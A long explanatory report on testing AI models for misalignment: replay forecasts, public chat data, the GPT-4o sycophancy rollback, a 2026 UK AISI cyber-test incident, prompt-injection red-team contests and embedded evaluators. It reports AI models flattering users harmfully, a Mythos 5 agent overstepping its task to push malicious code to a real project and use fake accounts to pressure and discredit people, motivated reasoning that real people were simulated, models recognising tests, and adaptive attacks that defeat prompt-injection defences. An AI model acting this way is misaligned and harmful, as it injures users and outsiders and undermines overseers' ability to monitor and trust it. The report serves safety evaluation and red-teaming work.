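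Astra also voiced awareness of being tested in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original tasks, which several models had carried out. Replays of agents with simulated tools may therefore be much easier to recognise as tests than replays of ordinary chat. To check whether this explained Astra's better behaviour, OpenAI left out every task in which either model voiced awareness. Astra still had 57% fewer serious results. This makes it less likely that Astra behaved better because it knew it was being tested, but it can't rule out awareness that the model didn't write down.

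### Reliance on visible reasoning

The monitor judged misalignment partly from each model's written reasoning, and according to the same system card, Astra's reasoning contains less incriminating information than Sol's. It is therefore unclear how much of the drop from 73 to 34 comes from better behaviour. If the monitor caught 80% of Sol's serious actions but only 40% of Astra's, the true numbers would be about 91 and 85. OpenAI argues that many highly destructive actions are obvious without the reasoning. This argument covers deleted files, but not deliberately poor work, which can look like an honest mistake.

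The publication Transformer calls it worrying that Astra recognises tests more often, reveals less in its reasoning and can control what it writes there. It quotes Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception and sabotage in staged scenarios. At the highest reasoning effort, Astra voiced awareness of being tested in 50.6% of Apollo's samples, and Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in its tests weren't substantial evidence about the model's alignment. This objection is weaker for the replay, where the rate was 9.6% and the result held when those tasks were excluded. The loss of visible reasoning affects both Apollo's tests and the replay, because even realistic conversations don't help if the grader can no longer recognise a failure.

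Earlier chat forecasts also depended on the model's reasoning. The category of fabricated facts, for example, covers claims that a model presents as true although its reasoning indicates otherwise. Without the reasoning, a grader can see that a claim is false but not whether it was fabricated or a mistake. In its study of o3's training, OpenAI also found that a model's words for graders can shift to terms such as "watchers" and "scoreboard". A monitor that looks only for familiar words would miss part of the behaviour.

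### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Nobody outside OpenAI can repeat these forecasts, because the conversations are private. WildChat is a public substitute, with a million conversations from April 2023 to May 2024. Its users got free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and agreed to have their anonymised chats published.

Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 of these conversations through five OpenAI models and compared the results with the real rates in ChatGPT. The forecasts correlated at 0.65 with the real rates on a logarithmic scale, and 95% were within a factor of 11. Calculator hacking appeared in GPT-5.1 at about the same rate as in real use, although no conversation in WildChat could have contained it.

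For the three newest models, Williams and colleagues reported that predictions were off by an average factor of 2.44 with WildChat and 1.75 with recent ChatGPT conversations. When they used WildChat to predict which of two models would misbehave less, they were right 63.9% of the time. That is better than chance, but an outside auditor shouldn't rely on it to rank two similar models.

WildChat did much worse on six behaviours involving agents and tools, such as inventing tool results or claiming to work in the background. Sheahan and Carroll report that the errors for these were about 37 times as large as for the other categories. They also give an average error of 3.6 for all eight kinds of misalignment, including these six. The two figures can't come from the same kind of average, so a few very large errors probably account for much of the 37-fold difference. A collection of short chats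 from 2023 and 2024 is a poor basis for auditing an agent. About two thirds of the sampled conversations had at most two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting.

Outsiders usually can't read a model's full reasoning either. Hiding it from the grader raised the average error for misaligned behaviour only from 3.6 to 4.0, but the effect varied by category, and the error for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled.

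Public conversations can also be used to compare models from different companies. Sheahan and Carroll had 15 models from four companies answer 10,000 WildChat prompts and asked GPT-5.4 to flag anything it considered misaligned. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, a tool from Anthropic that invents scenarios to provoke serious misbehaviour. The two methods ranked 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order.

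This close agreement is surprising, because everyday questions rarely give a model the chance to do anything dangerous. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that both scores may largely reflect common faults, such as made-up facts or poor judgement about what to refuse. If so, Petri's overall ranking is also weaker evidence about rare, serious misbehaviour than one would expect from its scenarios. Sheahan and Carroll also acknowledge that a judge from OpenAI may favour OpenAI's models. Replacing the judge with o3 hardly changed the models' order, but o3 is also an OpenAI model, so a judge from another company would have been a better check.

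WildChat is also a fixed suite that has been public since 2024, so developers may have trained on its conversations or tuned their models to it. A lasting public test would need a steady supply of new conversations, including long tasks with tools, from people who agree to share them. Developers would also have to keep comparing the results with their private data, as OpenAI did here, because outsiders can't tell on their own when a public sample has stopped resembling real use.

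## Two live tests that went wrong: GPT-4o in 2025 and a UK security test in 2026

A live test can show how people react to a new model's answers, unlike a replay, in which nobody receives them. But it also exposes real people to a model that may misbehave. In April 2025, OpenAI tried an update to its GPT-4o model on a small group of ChatGPT users, who liked it. OpenAI then released the update, but began withdrawing it four days later because the model flattered people. In July 2026, a model that the UK AI Security Institute was testing tried to plant malicious code in a real software project.

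### How an A/B test works

Suppose the rail company wants to know whether version B of its chatbot is better than version A. Its software randomly assigns each passenger one version for the whole test. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average in everything else, so a strike affects both equally. If passengers could choose, enthusiasts might pick the new version and rate it highly whatever its quality.

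The company chooses its measures before the test begins. Say it counts the share of rated answers that get a thumbs-up. After 5,000 ratings for each version, A has 80% and B has 82%. The standard error of the difference is

√(0.80 × 0.20 / 5,000 + 0.82 × 0.18 / 5,000) ≈ 0.8 percentage points

B's lead of 2 points therefore has a 95% margin of error of about 1.5 points, so it is probably not luck. (The margin is wider if many of the ratings come from the same passengers.)

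A stopping rule determines when the test ends. The simplest rule fixes the number of ratings in advance. If the company instead checks the results repeatedly and stops as soon as B's lead looks significant, it is more likely to mistake chance for a real difference. When the two versions are equally good, one check at the 5% level wrongly shows a difference 5% of the time, while five evenly spaced checks do so about 14% of the time. Statisticians correct for this by requiring stronger evidence at each check. A good rule also ends the test early if B is harming people, but that works only if the company measures the harm.

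### The GPT-4o update

GPT-4o's fault was sycophancy, the tendency to please users by praising or agreeing with them even when they are wrong. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to the training of the April update. In reinforcement learning, a model writes responses, reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. Each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

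One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also saw memory make the problem worse in some cases, though it had no evidence that this was common.

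The update did well in OpenAI's offline tests, which cover areas such as mathematics, coding and personality. In the A/B test, the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. The only warning came from some of the expert testers who talk to each new model before release, who said its behaviour felt slightly off. Some were more worried about its tone and style than about sycophancy, which the testing instructions didn't mention. OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but the release process had no test for it.

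The update had good results, but a few experts had a vague sense that something was wrong. OpenAI released it anyway, mainly because the users in the trial had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision.

The release began on 24 April and reached everyone the next day. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. Users soon complained about the flattery. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT gave affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness to a user who asked for them while pretending to have an eating disorder. OpenAI acknowledged that the model had also fuelled anger and urged people to act on impulse.

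By Sunday, OpenAI could see from feedback and its own monitoring that the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night, OpenAI changed the model's hidden instructions to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

### Why more users wouldn't have helped

The trial used real people asking real questions, so the situations weren't staged. But OpenAI says its A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, preferences between two answers, and usage patterns. All of these can improve when a model flatters people, and none can be used to tell flattery from good advice.

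If version B's flattery raises approval by 3 points and its worse advice lowers it by 1, the rail company will measure a gain of about 2 points, however many passengers take part. With 100 times as many ratings, the margin of error falls from 1.5 points to 0.15, and the company becomes even more confident in the wrong version.

OpenAI also used thumbs-ups both as a reward in the update's training and as a measure in the A/B test, so a good result partly confirmed that the model had learned to get them. Chatbot Arena has a similar weakness when developers tune their models to its voters' tastes.

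With a suitable measure, graders could have detected a fairly common fault in a small sample. For example, if the share of sycophantic replies had doubled from 5% to 10% (invented rates), they would have needed only about 430 replies from each version for an 80% chance of detecting the rise.

An average can also hide serious harm to a few users. If flattery pleases 999 people and encourages one to stop eating, the average rating rises. Some harm also takes time to appear. Someone might enjoy a week of encouragement and regret the resulting decision months later. OpenAI first explained, in a statement reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use changes over time. To find delayed harm, OpenAI would have needed a longer trial that asked users about the consequences.

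OpenAI's longer account doesn't give the trial's length, stopping rule or number of users, so outsiders can't calculate how precise the result was. Greater precision wouldn't have solved the problem, though.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and improve its A/B tests. It also planned to let volunteers try some new models first, and to announce even small updates along with their known limitations. Problems with deception, reliability or personality could now block a release, it said, even if the evidence was only a tester's judgement and the A/B results were good. This last change is the most important because testers' unease might reveal a fault that nobody has thought to measure, while sycophancy tests address one that OpenAI already knows about.

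### The UK security test

Unlike the A/B test of GPT-4o, which exposed only existing ChatGPT users, AISI's test reached people who had nothing to do with it. AISI tests how well AI agents can carry out cyberattacks, partly to find out what criminals could do with them. It places the agents in cyber ranges, simulated networks where they must find a protected piece of data. Between 25 and 28 July 2026, it ran seven models on two ranges, 122 times in all.

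AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the testers deliberately gave the agents access to the open internet, because a human attacker would have it and the agents needed to download tools. The testers had also switched off the developers' filters against hacking to measure the models' full ability. Both choices were common in such tests.

In 10 of the runs, agents went beyond the task and took 19 actions against real people or organisations. Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to complete its task through an unrelated open-source project. It submitted malicious code to the project, then used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it.

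A student in Texas warned the maintainer about the code, and the agent used another fake account to try to discredit him, according to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. But it acknowledged that several attempts had failed only because people were vigilant.

On 28 July, AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving a test system and shut down every run within an hour. By then, the activity had gone on for up to three days. The staff caught it through general security monitoring, because nobody had set up a system to watch the agents as they worked.

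AISI accepts part of the blame. In some runs, it had misconfigured the instructions, so the agent wrongly concluded that the task had no solution within its limits. But agents also attacked outsiders in runs with correct instructions, so the misconfiguration can't be the whole explanation. The testers hadn't told the agents to leave outsiders alone because they assumed that models with alignment training didn't need to be told.

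Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in 9 of Mythos 5's 43 runs, or 21%. The 95% interval would be roughly 10% to 36% if the runs were independent, but they weren't. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. One test in a live environment can change the conditions for the next, so the true uncertainty is larger. The 21% figure applies only to this kind of task, with internet access on and the filters off.

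### What the replays found

To find out why Mythos 5 attacked, AISI restarted the worst run from just before the model submitted the code. A simulator without internet access supplied the responses, so nothing the model did could reach anyone. During long tasks, software periodically replaces an agent's history with a summary. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) describe editing this summary to see which information would make the model stop.

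The team first removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated. Then they added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. They ran 25 restarts at each of nine levels, from no clarifications to all 16. The attack rate didn't fall, and with all 16, Mythos 5 continued in every restart. Continuing includes preparing an attack as well as attempting one. When the team also added an explicit instruction not to attack, the model still continued in 3 of 25 restarts.

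Anthropic's own replays gave similar results. Tech Times UK's *AI Showed No Mercy, Continuing Its Cyberattack* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 stopped by itself in 2% of replays that started in the middle or later stages of the attack, and in 5% of replays with added evidence that its targets were real.

Järviniemi and colleagues also asked the model directly about the situation, separately from the task. After about four clarifications, it usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. The model could therefore recognise the harm when asked, but this didn't carry over to its behaviour during the task. However, the clarifications appeared in a summary of earlier work, not in the user's instructions, where a model would normally find the limits of its task, so the experiment doesn't show that Mythos 5 would ignore a direct order from a user.

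When the team asked whether the maintainer was real, Mythos 5 often gave poor reasons for saying no. In 83% of its answers, it treated the maintainer's public mention of AI coding tools as a sign of a staged target, although many real programmers use them. In 12%, it cited the year 2026 as evidence of a simulation, but that was the current year. All the invalid reasons supported the conclusion that would let it carry on. Järviniemi and colleagues call this motivated reasoning and suspect that training which rewards finished tasks may encourage it. They couldn't test this because they had no access to details of the training.

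They therefore recommend that evaluators take bad behaviour seriously even if a model says its surroundings are simulated. In July, Mythos 5 said that real people were simulated.

To see whether the behaviour was more general, AISI also built 100 simulated scenarios in which an agent could attack an unrelated third party:

| Model | Runs | Share of runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code |
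|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Claude models released after Mythos 5 attacked far less often, but they also said much more often that they might be in an alignment test. Mythos 5 said this in only 2% of the runs whose reasoning the team analysed. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether better training or greater awareness of being tested explains the improvement. The evidence can't separate the two explanations because training and awareness changed at the same time.

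The low rates also depend on the situation. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 rarely or never tried to deliver malicious code in the 100 scenarios, yet all three frequently continued the attack in the restarts of the July run. A model may be more likely to continue an attack described in its own summary as work in progress than to start one. GPT-5.5 also mostly cited practical obstacles when explaining why it didn't complete an attack, so its rate might be above 0% where attacking is easier.

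GPT-6 Astra's result is the hardest to interpret because, in 89% of its runs, its reasoning included a statement that the tool results were fabricated. It may have attacked because it expected no consequences, though the attacks were still outside its instructions.

### Protecting people during live tests

Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) quotes Anthropic's call for a broader discussion of how to evaluate capable agents safely. This is difficult because open internet access and real users make a test more realistic but also put more people at risk.

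Asking for consent, as OpenAI plans to do by trying some models on volunteers, protects people who don't want to take part. But volunteers differ from other users. They may be more interested in technology and less likely to seek help in a crisis, which is when flattery can do the most damage. They may also judge answers more critically if they know that a model is experimental. Consent is harder to arrange for an agent on the open internet, since nobody can list in advance everyone it might contact. AISI could recruit maintainers who agree to receive malicious code, but these maintainers would probably check new contributions more carefully than usual.

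Agents that can attack strangers must therefore be contained. AISI (2026) now holds that a test environment must prevent harm even if the model behaves unexpectedly. It no longer gives agents internet access by default in its cyber tests, and is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an action as it happens. These measures take work and make the test less realistic. An agent that can't download an ordinary tool may look less capable than it is, and a closed imitation of the internet gives the model more clues that it is in a test.

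Containment can also fail without anyone noticing. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic's evaluation partner had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic found three of the cases in its first search, which covered about 141,000 transcripts. The fourth, from January 2026, was in a set of tests with internet access that this search had missed. A later search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious. Testers should therefore check from outside the test system that its internet connection is closed, rather than rely on its settings.

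Chat products can start with a small share of users and expand in stages. A fault that harms one user in a million would harm about 500 people among ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users, but only about five in a first stage of 1%. This limits the damage, though it doesn't make the test harmless. To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure with probability p, testers need about 3/p conversations. If every failure harms someone, the expected number of people harmed is

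p × 3/p = 3

The answer is the same however rare the failure is. Stopping at the first failure limits the number of people harmed to one at most, provided that a monitor catches every failure immediately. If it catches only half, about two people on average will be harmed by the time of the first alarm. Each stage also delays the release, and a stage of a few days can't reveal harm that takes months to appear.

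Staging does less to protect people from agents, because a single run can affect many outsiders. AISI's test had only 122 runs, and the attack on the software project happened in one of them. Testers also have to limit what each run can reach.

Replay exposes nobody to harm, and testers can repeat a dangerous moment under different conditions, as AISI did. But they still have to choose the right measures, and a replay of ChatGPT conversations in April 2025 would also have missed the flattery unless a grader had looked for it. Replay also can't show whether users come to depend on a model's praise over several weeks. Developers still need live trials for that, but they can try only versions that have passed a replay and decide beforehand which signs of harm will end the trial.

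## Red teams that rotate people and attacks

Replayed conversations and A/B tests include few people who are trying to break the model, so developers also have red teams attack it. Many recent red-team tests of AI agents concern prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in something the agent reads while working for someone else. For example, a passenger's scanned ticket might contain a hidden request to send refunds to another account. The attack works if the rail company's chatbot reads the ticket and follows the request.

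### Why a fixed set of attacks wears out

Suppose a red team finds 100 attacks that work on the chatbot. The company can train the next version to resist all 100, or add a filter that recognises them, and then report an attack success rate of 0%. That figure shows only that the company has dealt with the attacks it knew about. Overfitting matters more here than on an ordinary exam, because real attackers deliberately look for whatever the defence misses. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) similarly criticises fixed benchmarks because they measure resistance to a known set of attacks, but people read the result as resistance to attackers.

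Rotation means regularly replacing the testers, the attack set or both. If only the attacks change, the same testers will tend to try variations on what worked before. New testers also add little if they work through the old list.

At the start of a round, the organisers choose which version of the system to test, define what counts as a failure, and decide what the testers may see and interact with. They then recruit testers, usually with prize money, to attack the system in a simulated environment. Judges check each reported success. Afterwards, the developer receives the successful attacks and tries to fix the faults behind them.

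From then on, the organisers should retire those attacks from the score, because the next version may have been trained on them. Retired attacks are still useful for checking old repairs, since one that works again shows that an old fault has come back. But if they all fail, that is little evidence that the system can resist new attacks.

Organisers can also hold some attacks back to measure how well a repair works on attacks the developer hasn't seen. Suppose they give the developer 100 of 200 successful attacks, chosen at random, and keep the rest secret. If 2% of the disclosed attacks and 40% of the secret ones still work on the next version, the developer has mostly fixed the specific attacks it was shown. Organisers need to keep near-copies in the same half, because a repair will look better than it is if the secret attacks include rewordings of disclosed ones.

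### Dynabench

Researchers tried this kind of rotation on ordinary language tasks before they applied it to agents. *Dynabench* (2021) describes a public website where people wrote test items for tasks such as reading comprehension and judging sentiment. Over several rounds, they tried to write items that the current model got wrong and other people got right. Each round's items became training and test data, and a newly trained model became the next target.

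Evidence is mixed on whether the gains carried over to other data. In 2021, Divyansh Kaushik and colleagues randomly assigned crowdworkers to write reading comprehension questions either to fool a model or with no model involved. Models trained on the adversarial questions usually did better on other adversarial questions, but worse on a varied collection from other sources. A year later, Eric Wallace and colleagues ran 20 rounds of a similar process, compared with one to three in earlier projects. On a test written by experts, their models made 26% fewer errors than models trained on ordinary data. But all their items were about a small set of texts, so it is unclear how widely the improvement applies.

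*A Theory of Dynamic Benchmarks* (2022) proves that when data collection and training simply alternate, progress can stall after three rounds. Stalling isn't inevitable, so the proof is compatible with Wallace's result. A company that retrains its chatbot on a red team's attacks should also check how the new version handles ordinary conversations, because it may resist attackers better but serve passengers worse.

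### The Gray Swan competitions

Gray Swan, a security company in Pittsburgh, runs public red-teaming contests on its website, the Arena, which is unrelated to Chatbot Arena. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on the contest Gray Swan held with AISI from 8 March to 6 April 2025. Testers attacked 22 anonymous models in 44 simulated jobs, such as that of a clerk with access to medical records. New tasks appeared in four weekly waves. Automated judges scored the attempts, and testers could appeal to human experts.

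Almost 2,000 people competed for $171,800, making about 1.8 million attempts. More than 62,000 attempts (3.4%) succeeded, and testers got every model to commit every type of violation they targeted. The same paper also gives an average success rate of 12.7%, but defines that rate by user sessions. One session can contain many attempts, which probably explains most of the difference. Anyone comparing two contests therefore has to check whether their success rates use the same unit.

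Gray Swan then selected 4,700 of the successful attacks and ran them on 19 models, including two that had not taken part. With ten attacks per task, most models failed nearly all the tasks. The company decided to keep this collection private and refresh it through later contests, so developers couldn't tune their models to it.

A later contest covered only prompt injection and was harder to win, because the agent had to carry out the harmful action and give the user a final answer that concealed it. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports 464 participants, about 272,000 attempts and 8,648 successes against 13 models. Success rates ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Each developer received the attacks on its own models, and AISI and its American counterpart received the full data.

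The contest became a regular event. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds in the last quarter of 2025, the first quarter of 2026, and April, June, July and August. In October, Gray Swan opened its largest round so far, with $300,000 in prizes and new scenarios every week, as Kahn (2026) reports in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*. Gray Swan also runs private contests, in which vetted testers who have signed confidentiality agreements sometimes attack models running without their usual safeguards.

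Finding new testers is getting harder. The first contest, in 2024, targeted chatbots, and the best tester was a lawyer from Melbourne. Attacking an agent takes more technical skill, and Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that fewer people are now both able and willing to do it. The company has added training exercises for beginners. If there are still fewer skilled testers in later rounds, attack success rates could fall even if no model has become safer.

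### Defences against attackers who adapt

A test that uses new attacks can still be easy. It is harder when the attackers are adaptive, meaning they study how the defence responds and change their attacks accordingly. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) used adaptive attacks to test 12 published defences against prompt injection or jailbreaks, in which users get a model to break its own rules. The reported success rate of attacks was near zero for most of these defences. The team chose the automated attack it thought most likely to work against each one, ran it with plenty of computing power, and checked the successes by hand. Most of the defences then failed more than 90% of the time.

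| Defence | How it works | Success of fixed attacks | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Marks the text the model should trust | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the untrusted text | As low as 1% | Above 95% |
| MetaSecAlign | Trains the model on examples of attacks | 2% | 96% |

Nasr and colleagues also held a contest with more than 500 human testers. On a selected set of cases, the testers collectively succeeded every time, while an automated search succeeded in 69%. The search therefore missed attacks that people could find, but a typical tester might not do better than the search, because the human result combines the efforts of hundreds of people.

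These attackers had advantages that criminals may lack. Against filters, for example, the search program received the filter's confidence score after each try. But an attack on one defence, MELON, succeeded 76% of the time even without using any knowledge of how MELON works. An attack that used full knowledge succeeded 95% of the time.

Studies from 2026 mostly also found that adaptive attacks succeeded more often than fixed ones, but by smaller margins. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared the most successful fixed attack on each defence with the most successful adaptive one. On one small model, the average success rate rose from 21.7% to 41.8%. On another, the gap was 11.5 points. Defences that had looked strongest against fixed attacks, including MELON, failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive ones. The two studies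 used different models and attackers, so the success rate of adaptive attacks, like that of fixed attacks, doesn't depend on the defence alone.

Adaptive programs don't always do better than fixed attacks. In *AutoDojo* (2026), an adaptive program got through most defences that had stopped the fixed attacks, but it did worse than the fixed attacks in a few cases, mainly against weak defences. A careful tester therefore runs both and reports the higher success rate.

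*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a program that attacked nine set-ups more than 20,000 times, trying to extract secrets planted in the model's instructions. Every set-up that relied on the model to protect itself eventually leaked. The one defence that held used ordinary software to check each answer before the user saw it, and it leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Such a check is easy to write when the exact secrets are known. It would be much harder to write one that recognises a bad refund decision.

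A large collection of attacks can also contain only a few distinct ideas. *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (Zorz, 2026) reports an experiment with two automated attack tools, which produced 7,132 and 4,282 working attacks. Researchers retrained the same small model on each collection, then exposed both versions to three new attacks. At worst, the version trained on the larger collection failed at 19 of 40 tasks and the other at 11. The researchers suspect that the more productive tool kept rewording a few ideas. A difference of eight tasks could be chance, but the larger collection gave the weaker defence in three of the four set-ups they tried. Organisers who retire attacks should therefore sort them by idea, so that they don't replace an attack with a reworded version of it.

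### What a success rate measures

Claude Opus 4.5's 0.5% describes the contestants' attempts, which weren't a sample from its operational profile, so it shouldn't be read as a failure rate in real use. Few real users attack an agent, and attackers rarely resemble contestants competing for a prize. Even OpenAI's difficult prompts, which came from real users, poorly predicted how its models' behaviour would change in ordinary use.

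The rate isn't a stable measure of resistance to attack either, because it changes with the mix of attacks even when the models stay the same. Dziemian and colleagues later reran 2,679 of the attacks that had succeeded against at least one model. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 45% of these, compared with 8.5% of contest attempts, and Opus 4.5 failed in 2.5%, compared with 0.5%. Gemini had been the weakest model in the contest by a wide margin, but two others did worse on the rerun.

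The average success rate also doesn't show how the successes cluster. Opus 4.5 faced about 12,000 attempts in 37 scenarios, or roughly 320 per scenario. If testers had spread their attempts evenly and every attempt had an independent 0.5% chance of success, we would expect them to break about 30 scenarios, but they broke 13. Some scenarios were probably much easier than others, or attracted more effort, so the average is a poor estimate for most of them.

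Successes also depend on a few individuals. One person submitted all 63 of the nearly identical attacks that used the most widely usable template, and these worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Three of the next four groups of near-identical attacks also came from one person each. Without those four people, the contest might have missed several general weaknesses. Timing also affects the results. OpenAI's o3 joined the 2025 contest late, when testers had already had weeks of practice, which may have inflated attackers' success rate against it.

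Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks, because the testers could see the conversation and knew exactly which action to aim for. Despite these advantages, the rates aren't an upper bound for skilled attackers. They average over beginners and experts, and a skilled attacker with the same information could succeed far more often.

A confirmed success does show that a flaw exists in that version. Testers should repeat the attack several times before reporting it, because a model's output varies from one run to the next. Many of the contest's successful attacks didn't work reliably when the team reran them on the same model.

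A round that finds nothing supports, at most, a claim about how much effort failed to find a flaw. For the software check that leaked nothing, the claim would be that one adaptive program, with a given amount of computing power, failed to extract the planted secrets in 15,000 attacks. The zero-failure bound would put the leak rate at no more than 1 in 5,000, but it requires independent draws from the situations the claim is about, and these attacks were neither independent nor drawn from what future attackers will try. As Nasr and colleagues put it, such a test can at best fail to prove that a defence is broken.

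### Estimating how many flaws remain

Two teams can learn from the overlap between their results. Biologists use this idea, called capture-recapture, to estimate fish populations. They mark the first catch, release it, and check what share of the second catch is marked.

Suppose two red teams test the same version of the rail company's chatbot without talking to each other. Team A finds 40 flaws and team B finds 30, of which 12 are also on A's list. B has found 12 of A's 40 flaws, or 30%. If B finds 30% of flaws in general, its 30 finds imply about 100 in all:

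N ≈ (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

Together the teams have found 58 different flaws, so about 42 remain. This estimate is rough because the teams found only 12 flaws in common. A standard calculation gives a 95% interval of about 65 to 130 for the total number of flaws.

The formula assumes that a flaw found by A is no easier for B to find than any other. Testers who read the same articles and learned the same tricks will break that assumption. Suppose the chatbot really has 200 flaws, 40 of them obvious and 160 obscure, and both teams are much better at finding the obvious ones:

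| | Actual number | Found by A | Found by B | Expected in common |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious flaws | 40 | 24 (60%) | 18 (45%) | 10.8 |
| Obscure flaws | 160 | 16 (10%) | 12 (7.5%) | 1.2 |
| Total | 200 | 40 | 30 | 12 |

The teams see the same totals as before and again estimate 100 flaws, half the true number. They would think 42 flaws were left when there were 142, and they couldn't detect the error from the two lists' totals.

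In practice, teams are likely to share habits. Dziemian and colleagues note that their contestants may have come up with similar attacks because they already knew the same techniques. The estimate is therefore best treated as a rough minimum. But it can be too high if the teams specialise. If A tests only refunds and B mostly tests timetables, they will find few of the same flaws, however many each finds, and the formula will overestimate the total.

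To use capture-recapture, a company should have at least two teams test the same version before any repairs. If the developer repairs the flaws team A found before team B starts, B can't rediscover them, and the overlap can't be used to estimate the total number of flaws. The teams also have to agree on what counts as one flaw, since a team that lists 60 wordings of a single attack as 60 flaws would make the estimate wrong.

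### Evaluators inside the companies

Anthropic and OpenAI have recently tried nearly the opposite of rotation, bringing in outside evaluators to work alongside their own staff. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to get employee-like access. Сизов's *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026) reports that the six evaluators get company laptops, desks and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can demand redactions of certain categories of information, such as customer data and model designs. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

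In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its evaluators. These pilots have a narrower scope. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) explains that six people from Apollo will spend four months looking for attempts by models to undermine their own alignment or oversight. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) calls the programme much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised.

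The main argument for embedding evaluators is that it gives them more access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that some recent incidents began long before release, so no test of the finished model could have caught them. A contestant on a website can't see how a model behaves during training, or whether the company's monitors cover all the places where staff use it. Embedded evaluators might also be able to check whether a repair removed the cause of a flaw or only blocked the reported attack.

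But people who work with a company's staff every day may come to share their assumptions about what could go wrong, and then the two groups' findings will overlap for the same reason the red teams' did. VentureBeat reports that when Anthropic and OpenAI tested each other's models in 2025, Anthropic said no single research team could explore every useful idea for a test.

Critics also doubt that the evaluators are independent. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. Gyges also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies. Funding is another problem. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators but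 has said that pooled or government funding would be better.

METR could state its main conclusions freely in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, so readers can't check much of METR's reasoning. METR still had more freedom than in June, when, as METR (2026) disclosed, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve its report on GPT-5.6 Sol.

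Public contests aren't fully independent either. AI companies sponsor the prizes, and employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta are among the co-authors of the 2026 contest paper. But the testers are hundreds of strangers who earn money by finding faults, so a company can't easily get them all on its side. However, these testers lack the inside access that would show them where to look. Embedded evaluators could give them some of that knowledge by turning internal incidents into scenarios for the next public round. They could also keep the held-back attacks away from the people who train the model.

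A standing team also needs new members from time to time. Anthropic compares its arrangement to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks. American regulators generally move a lead examiner to another bank after about five years, so that the examiner doesn't get too close to the people they supervise.

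## Failures too rare or too selective to appear in a sample

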